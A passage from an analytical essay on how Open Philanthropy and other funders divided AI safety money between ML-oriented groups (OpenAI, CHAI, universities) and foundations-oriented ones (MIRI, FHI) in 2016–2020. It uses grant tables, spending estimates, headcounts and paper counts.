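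Deducting only governance would reduce FHI's total much less, since Open Philanthropy put governance at under 35% of each of FHI's general awards. Open Philanthropy also lists two grants that were more than 90% for governance, one in 2018 for Allan Dafoe and one in 2020 for the Governance of AI Program. It files neither under FHI's name, so the $16.9 million understates what it gave for work at the institute. These two grants belong only in a count that includes policy work.

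### Extending the count by one month

MIRI leads CHAI if the count stops at the end of 2020, but CHAI's $12.0 million renewal in January 2021 brings its total to $17.7 million, ahead of MIRI's $14.6 million. At that point, MIRI was still in the first year of its two-year 2020 award.

The renewal was probably about $0.6 million smaller before the April 2024 update. EA Forum's older total for CHAI was just over $17.1 million, and subtracting the $5.8 million awarded by 2020 leaves about $11.4 million. CHAI would overtake MIRI with either figure.

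Statements such as "MIRI received two and a half times as much as CHAI" need care. This one is correct for awards up to December 2020, but much of the gap exists because MIRI's last renewal came 11 months before CHAI's.

### The same awards year by year

Spreading each award evenly over its term removes part of this chance effect of timing. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, counting awards of unknown length in the year Open Philanthropy made them.

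| Year | OpenAI | CHAI, with BERI | Other universities and students | MIRI | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 0.46 | – | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2017 | 8.33 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| 2018 | 10.00 | 1.11 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 2.04 |
| 2019 | 10.00 | 1.44 | 2.35 | 2.47 | 4.08 |
| 2020 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 3.08 | 5.79 | 6.61 |
| Total | 30.00 | 6.09 | 7.62 | 10.32 | 14.85 |

Each of the twelve comparisons has the same leader as before, but the margins change. OpenAI and CHAI now lead MIRI and FHI by 39% instead of 14%, because the whole OpenAI grant falls within the period, while $4.2 million of MIRI's 2020 award and $2.0 million of FHI's 2018 award fall outside it.

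From 2017 to 2019, OpenAI accounted for 73% to 80% of the ML-oriented money each year. Its grant ran out in early 2020, just as MIRI's largest award began. The ML-oriented total fell from $13.8 million to $6.3 million in 2020, while the total for MIRI and FHI rose from $6.5 million to $12.4 million. Someone who looked only at 2018 would conclude that Open Philanthropy strongly favoured ML-oriented groups, but could easily conclude the opposite from 2020 alone.

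The totals for 2020 probably exaggerate the change. FHI's total includes $2.5 million for students and scholars whose posts lasted beyond that year, and it had trouble spending its 2018 award. MIRI's total is high because spreading awards evenly over time makes three of them overlap. MIRI, using its own method, put Open Philanthropy's support for 2020 at $4.4 million, not $5.8 million. If OpenAI and FHI are excluded, the lower figure puts MIRI behind CHAI and the other university groups, which had $4.6 million, instead of ahead of them.

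### What the groups spent

A count of one funder's awards leaves out DeepMind and Google Brain. Farquhar's survey for AI Impacts included them and is the only source that gives spending for both sides on roughly the same basis. His figures are in millions of dollars and end with a forecast for 2017. The FHI column covers work on AI strategy, including the centre FHI ran with money from the Future of Life Institute.

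| Year | DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain safety teams, and CHAI | MIRI | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 0.93 |
| 2016 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 2.60 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

MIRI spent slightly more than the four ML-oriented groups combined in 2016, but Farquhar expected those groups to spend more than MIRI in 2017. MIRI forecast spending of $2.25 million for 2017, a little more than Farquhar expected but still less than the ML-oriented groups' projected total. If FHI is counted with MIRI, the two spent more than the ML-oriented groups in 2016, at $2.95 million to $1.65 million, and were projected to do so again in 2017, at $3.8 million to $2.6 million.

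The $100,000 gap in 2016 is too small to mean much. Farquhar probably overestimated DeepMind's spending, and a figure of $450,000 instead of $1 million would widen MIRI's lead to $650,000. But he also listed 20 smaller technical projects, mostly at universities, that together spent about $1.2 million that year. With his original company figures, MIRI's lead disappears if a tenth of this money paid for ML-oriented research.

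No equivalent survey covers 2020. MIRI spent $7.4 million that year and CHAI spent $1.65 million, so the three companies would have had to spend $5.75 million for the ML-oriented groups to match MIRI. At the central estimate of $600,000 per researcher, that would pay for about ten people. The plausible range for the three teams together was 11 to 45, so the ML-oriented groups would have outspent MIRI even at the low end. At $300,000 per researcher, the same amount would pay for about 19 people, and MIRI would have spent more if the teams had fewer than that.

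The lower cost removes some of the effect of high company salaries, so MIRI is more likely to lead in research effort than in dollars. But other universities also did ML-oriented work. If they spent the $3.1 million that the even spread assigns to 2020, the ML-oriented side totals at least $8.0 million, which is more than MIRI's total even assuming the smallest teams and the lowest cost.

Over the five years, the companies spent between $12 million and $78 million on safety. CHAI spent about $5.7 million, if Farquhar's forecast for 2017 was right. Together, they spent between $18 million and $84 million, while MIRI spent about $19.8 million. MIRI would lead only if nearly every uncertain number was at its lowest. ML-oriented groups therefore very probably outspent MIRI over the period, though MIRI may have been slightly ahead at the start.

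Including FHI makes the comparison uncertain again. Its 2020 spending is unknown, but spreading its 2018 award evenly gives $4.1 million. Adding MIRI's spending brings the total to $11.5 million, compared with $8.3 million to $29 million for CHAI and the companies at $600,000 per researcher. Most of that range still favours the ML-oriented groups, and FHI's figure includes much work that was not technical safety research.

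### Later compilations

Later estimates of total spending can be used to check the scale of these figures. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated that people spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing the risks from AI in 2020. Adding MIRI, CHAI, the other university groups, FHI at $4.1 million and the companies at $600,000 per researcher gives $23 million to $43 million. This is within Ord's range, but the range is so wide that only a large mistake would put the total outside it.

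80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The groups in the year-by-year table account for about $20 million that year, half of it OpenAI's. Governance funding, which belongs to neither side of the comparison, probably explains part of the difference. Open Philanthropy lists a 2019 award to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, more than 90% of it for governance.

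Counting only grants in Open Philanthropy's category for AI risk would exclude all of FHI's awards except the $2.0 million from 2017. The total for MIRI and FHI would fall from $31.5 million to $16.6 million, and OpenAI and CHAI would lead by more than two to one instead of by 14%. In the wide count, this rule would put the ML-oriented side ahead even without OpenAI, by $21.1 million to $16.6 million.

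### Results that do not depend on a single choice

Neither side leads under every rule, but some narrower results are stable. If the whole OpenAI grant counts, the ML-oriented side received more from Open Philanthropy over the five years, whether or not FHI or the other universities are included and whether or not the awards are spread evenly. MIRI received more than CHAI from awards dated up to December 2020, and it also spent more in 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2020. If the period is extended by a month, CHAI received more from awards, but the spending result does not change.

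If OpenAI is given little weight, which side received more depends on how FHI is counted. With FHI's full total included, the foundations-oriented side leads in both the narrow and the wide count. Without FHI, MIRI received more than CHAI but less than the university groups as a whole, though the gap is narrow if the fellowships are left out. The claim that Open Philanthropy gave more to foundations-oriented than to ML-oriented research is therefore hard to support without either counting FHI's policy and biosecurity work or ignoring most of the professors Open Philanthropy funded.

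## What the totals do and do not show about priorities

Leaving out FHI, Open Philanthropy awarded $35.8 million to OpenAI and CHAI and $14.6 million to MIRI. It is tempting to conclude that the field thought ML-oriented research mattered more. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Open Philanthropy chose recipients by the type of research they did.
2. The groups had equal room for more funding.
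3. A dollar bought similar work on both sides.
4. The money paid for the research that the recipient's label suggests.
5. Open Philanthropy spoke for the field.

Each premise is true of some grants and false of others. The opposite conclusion, drawn from MIRI's lead over CHAI, needs the same five.

### Did the funder choose by type of research?

MIRI's 2016 grant is the clearest case of a judgement about a research approach affecting the size of an award, since doubts about agent foundations were the main reason it was only $500,000. The awards to Liang, Bengio and other professors are weaker evidence, because Open Philanthropy also wanted to train young researchers and make the subject respectable. These awards and MIRI's 2016 grant total $8.5 million. Adding MIRI's 2017 award, which depended partly on a favourable review of logical induction, brings the sum to $12.2 million, or 15% of the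 $82.6 million that Open Philanthropy awarded to all the groups.

Funders gave most of the other 85% for different reasons. Open Philanthropy wanted influence at OpenAI, an academic home for safety research at CHAI, and strategy, biosecurity and training at FHI. A committee set MIRI's last two awards while comparing MIRI with organisations that did no AI research. The totals also omit Open Philanthropy's largest AI award of the period, $55 million in 2019 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, nearly all of it for governance. If dollars measured priorities, policy would rank above both kinds of technical research.

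### Room for more funding

A small grant can mean that the funder had doubts or that the recipient could not use more. MIRI's $500,000 shows the funder's reluctance, because Soares wanted a budget of $3 million to $4 million. Bengio received a similar annual sum, $400,000, but that was all he thought he could use.

How much more money a group could use also changed from year to year. Larks, a pseudonymous donor with a background in institutional investment, reviewed the field every year from 2016 and compared each organisation's output with its budget. Larks liked CHAI's research in 2017 but did not donate, because CHAI was not looking for more money. In 2020, Larks thought that CHAI could make the most credible use of more money among the groups doing first-class technical research. Larks did not expect an extra donation to make much difference at DeepMind, OpenAI or FHI.

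The 2020 review also lists reserves of about $3.9 million in cash and pledges for CHAI, enough for 1.8 years of planned spending, and $13.4 million for MIRI, enough for 2.1 years. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI two and a half times as much as CHAI, yet the two groups' reserves would last about equally long. MIRI's larger grant total may therefore reflect its larger budget more than a stronger preference by Open Philanthropy for its research.

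### Was the field short of money or people?

Slow growth in spending is poor evidence of low priority if the main shortage was of qualified people. 80,000 Hours made the general argument in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which proposed asking leaders how they would trade off extra funding against potential hires. Higher salaries would not necessarily end the shortage, because money and labour are imperfect substitutes and there are many kinds of labour.

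80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) asked 37 people, most of them at organisations in the effective altruism movement, how they valued hires relative to donations. According to *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), the organisations would usually give up more than $1 million in donations to get the right senior person three years earlier, and several hundred thousand dollars for a junior one. These answers suggest that the organisations placed a high value on people, but they are not specific to AI safety, because the respondents also included animal charities and 80,000 Hours itself. The question was also about the right person, who can be worth far more than the next applicant.

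A reader of the survey pointed out that many people in the movement could not get hired by the organisations that said they needed talent. Both can be true if employers lacked a few particular skills and had plenty of applicants without them. A commenter on *EA doesn't have a talent gap* welcomed its attempt to consider each cause separately, but objected that organisations calling themselves effective altruist did only a small part of the work that mattered. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* makes the more modest claim that global health was shorter of money than work on catastrophic risks was, and that both could use more funding. It adds that universities, government and companies could employ many more people than effective altruist nonprofits.

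Evidence from AI safety itself mostly supports the view that the field was short of people. MIRI planned to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019 and had added two by its 2018 fundraiser. CHAI spent only two-thirds of its 2019 budget. The Long-Term Future Fund, then under Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, made one small grant related to AI safety in 2017 and kept the other 96% of its money. But other constraints can easily be mistaken for a shortage of people. Larks thought in 2020 that FHI was limited by talent more than money, whereas Sandberg, who worked there, blames a university department's hiring freeze.

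The gap probably widened over the period. *Is effective altruism growing* estimates that the money committed to the movement grew by about 37% a year from 2015, while its membership grew by 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020. But much of the growth in money came in 2020 and 2021, so the two growth rates were closer in the years when Open Philanthropy made most of these grants.

Funders could increase the number of researchers only slowly, and more easily on the ML-oriented side. A professor of machine learning could take on three more doctoral students in an existing laboratory, whereas MIRI was looking for an unusual kind of mathematician that no university department trained in large numbers. Even a funder with no preference between the two approaches would have found more ML-oriented work to fund.

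### What a dollar bought

The cost per person varied so much that equal sums could pay for very different amounts of work. Open Philanthropy's 2019 fellowships cost about $58,000 per student per year. MIRI's 2016 budget was $250,000 per research fellow, and DeepMind's staff cost roughly $600,000 each in 2018–2020. One DeepMind employee cost about as much as ten PhD students, although spending on either would count as ML-oriented. A senior researcher may achieve more than ten students, but the difference in cost is not enough to establish that.

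Counting people avoids this problem. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had the equivalent of four to seven full-time safety researchers. By headcount, MIRI was at least level with the three companies combined. AI Impacts also judged MIRI's agenda to be the "largest coherent research project" in technical safety, and wanted more senior academics to develop rival agendas to add diversity.

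Later counts are less useful. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) collects several, including about 30 researchers in 2017, according to Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours; about 50 working full-time on technical safety in 2020, according to Vox; and fewer than 100 in 2021. None of these figures separates the two approaches, and their definitions probably differ. CHAI alone had around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers in 2020. If Vox counted them all, that would leave only about 20 people at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and everywhere else, so Vox must have used a narrow definition.

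Estimates made years later can be worse. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) implies more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, but the same author's 2022 model had fewer than 50. The newer model gives each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since it opened. It therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2016, when AI Impacts counted three or four. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, and the author accepted that the model's figure of about 50 was too high.

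### What the money paid for

OpenAI and FHI are the obvious cases in which a recipient's label is a poor guide to its work, but the fellowships raise the same doubt on a smaller scale. In 2020 Larks looked through the abstracts of papers by the 2018 fellows and found that more than half the fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020. Only one had co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy told Larks that the programme was partly meant to build a community, so it may have worked as intended. But counting its cost as spending on ML-oriented safety research would include a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

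Both groups also produced papers that fit the other's approach. CHAI's output for 2020 included a paper by Halpern and Piermont on the logic of agents who become aware of possibilities they had not considered, which Larks filed under agent foundations. MIRI's output included a comparison of safety proposals that mostly involved machine learning. In 2017, however, MIRI's foundations label was more accurate than its plans had suggested. Larks had thought its 2016 turn towards machine learning was a mistake, but found that most of its published work was still on agent foundations.

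Papers provide a rough check on the money. Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, collected about 360 papers that 17 organisations with an interest in AI safety produced from 2016 to 2020. The largest contributors to technical safety were CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI is missing from that list, although it spent over three times as much as CHAI in those years. (Larks reports that MIRI spent $1.9 million in 2017 and $6.05 million in 2019, which would raise its five-year total slightly, to about $20.5 million.)

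MIRI kept most of its results private from 2018, and Riedel and Deibel leave blog and forum posts out of their analysis. When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed to posts on its own research forum. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that MIRI wasted its money. FHI's high position also calls for caution, because FHI often wrote papers with other groups, and Riedel and Deibel divide the credit equally among the organisations involved, whatever each contributed.

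Whether output rose or fell between 2019 and 2020 depends on which formats are counted. The 17 organisations' technical papers fell from 73 to 50, but with blog posts and other web content included, the count rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in papers, and they call the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". Their technical category combines agent foundations with machine learning, so readers cannot tell from the published totals which approach produced more.

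### Did the funder speak for the field?

Larks and Open Philanthropy changed their minds about MIRI in opposite directions. In 2016 Larks endorsed MIRI, largely because of logical induction, while Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a third of the amount it had considered. In 2017 Larks made a significant donation to MIRI. By the end of 2020 Open Philanthropy had made its largest award to MIRI, but Larks would no longer endorse funding MIRI, a large organisation that had shown so little tangible evidence for years. Soon after Larks published that judgement, MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed.

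Larks is only one donor and was once a summer fellow at MIRI, which makes the initial enthusiasm less surprising and the later refusal more surprising. Open Philanthropy's committee may also have known more, because its members could discuss private work. Still, two careful observers who shared a concern about catastrophic risk disagreed about the organisation. Whichever was right, Open Philanthropy's grants do not show what the whole field thought.

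Other funders made different choices. Over the five years, MIRI got about half its budget from sources other than Open Philanthropy, including hundreds of individual donors. DeepMind funded machine-learning safety research with its own money. Researchers also disagreed within their own organisations. In 2020 Andrew Critch, who worked at CHAI, argued that agent foundations and value learning, one of CHAI's main subjects, were both less useful for preventing human extinction than many people supposed.

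### One large funder and a small circle of advisers

Open Philanthropy had far more influence than any other funder. Larks estimated that it spent about $19 million on AI in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund granted about $1.5 million that year, roughly two-thirds of it for AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $1.2 million for AI in its first round. If its second round was the same size, Open Philanthropy spent more than five times as much as the two funds together.

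The smaller funds were not fully independent of Open Philanthropy either. In 2017 Beckstead was running the Long-Term Future Fund while also investigating grants at Open Philanthropy. Larks thought he was probably the most important funder of AI safety research, and worried that the field's health depended on one person, however good. By 2020 a committee of five ran the fund, but one of its members, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

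The four technical advisers who assessed MIRI in 2016 had similar backgrounds and had just written a paper together on safety problems in machine learning. Two of them worked at OpenAI, which received $30 million the following year. A third, Jacob Steinhardt, later became a professor at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy awarded $1.1 million for his students' research there. If all four advisers undervalued an approach, it had few other ways to get a large grant.

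Such concentration could distort research even if funders never told anyone what to study. People who need money learn what a funder likes and propose more of it. The need for money had already influenced FHI's choice of subjects in its early years and delayed MIRI's move to private research. Students may be especially easy to influence because they are still choosing a subject. Open Philanthropy committed $5.9 million to three classes of fellows in AI and machine learning, and no programme of similar size existed for students of agent foundations.

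Open Philanthropy deliberately funded work it doubted. It funded MIRI partly in case its own reviewers were wrong, and it supported Liang and Bengio despite disagreements or doubts about their plans. MIRI's history is particularly hard to reconcile with the claim that money pushed researchers towards machine learning. After 2016, MIRI did less work on its machine-learning agenda and made its research harder to inspect, and Open Philanthropy then gave it larger grants.

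That is a good answer for MIRI, which was already well known and had other donors. It applies less well to an unknown researcher with an unusual idea, whom a funder might never have investigated. Deliberate variety also depends on the funder continuing to want it. Open Philanthropy provided 69% of MIRI's income in 2020, so MIRI could have been forced to shrink if Open Philanthropy had changed its mind.

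Open Philanthropy usually tried to limit a group's dependence on it by paying for no more than about half of the group's budget. Larks disliked this policy because it made charities spend money on fundraising, made other donors repeat the research into them, and could leave good projects without enough money if nobody else funded them. The policy also makes the size of a grant harder to interpret, because a funder that stops at half of a budget may value the work as much as one that pays for all of it.

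### Was the field about agent foundations before GPT-3?

Two opposed descriptions of AI safety in the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 are each right about part of that period. One is that the field was mainly about agent foundations and turned to machine learning only when language models became impressive. The other is that ML-oriented safety was already central.

The first description fits 2014, when MIRI accounted for about half of all spending and FHI did mostly strategy. It was already doubtful by 2016, when MIRI was still the largest technical group but spent 27% of the field's $6.56 million. MIRI's share was 38% of technical spending alone, which covers MIRI, the ML-oriented groups and smaller technical projects, mostly at universities. From the middle of that year, MIRI was also supposed to spend about half its research time on machine learning. In 2020 MIRI's spending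 was between 17% and 32% of the estimated total for the groups in this comparison.

ML-oriented work had also become substantial several years before GPT-3. Larks counted about 95 papers in 2017 on the problems that Open Philanthropy's advisers had described in 2016. In what was possibly Larks's favourite paper of 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs using human judgements of the programs' behaviour. In 2020 OpenAI used a similar method to train a language model to summarise text, and people on average preferred its summaries to those written by humans. One of the main techniques for making language models follow people's wishes therefore came from safety research that began before GPT-3.

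AI safety was not central to AI research as a whole. OpenAI spent perhaps 4% of its money on safety in 2016. In 2022, Todd compared about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people making AI more capable. Much of the ML-oriented safety research of 2017 was about robots, games and image recognition, so it was not simply an early version of today's work on chatbots.

Published reviews can understate either ML-oriented or foundations-oriented work, depending on what they leave out. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* barely covers interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool one) or uncertainty estimation, because Shah had not been following them closely. Riedel and Deibel exclude papers that researchers would probably have written without concern about transformative AI, which removes much of the work on adversarial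 examples. Both choices make ML-oriented safety look smaller, while leaving out blog posts and private research makes agent foundations look smaller.

Agent foundations was the largest single agenda at the start of the period, but it did not account for most of the field's spending in 2016 or 2020. ML-oriented groups very probably spent more over the five years, but their spending was spread across companies and universities that had no common programme. Someone reading MIRI's work in 2016 and someone reading machine-learning papers in 2019 could easily have formed opposite impressions of the field.

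### How to draw a conclusion from funding data

1. Decide whose priorities are in question. Open Philanthropy, individual donors, companies and researchers made different choices.
2. Read the funder's reasons for the largest grants. Set aside any that it made mainly for something other than the research, such as a board seat or a training programme.
3. Compare each award with what the group asked for or could have used. A group that received everything it wanted may rank higher with the funder than one that received more money.
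4. Convert dollars into researchers, or apply one standard cost to everyone, before making any claim about effort.
5. Check the result against a measure with different weaknesses, such as headcount or papers. If the two disagree, find out why before choosing between them.
6. Trace important figures to their origin. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the 2017 estimate of the field's spending as about $9 million, while AI Impacts' copy of the same post gives $10.5 million.
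7. Make the claim no broader than the evidence. Open Philanthropy's records strongly support the statement that in 2016 its doubts about agent foundations led it to give MIRI less than it otherwise would have. They do not support the statement that the field as a whole preferred machine learning.
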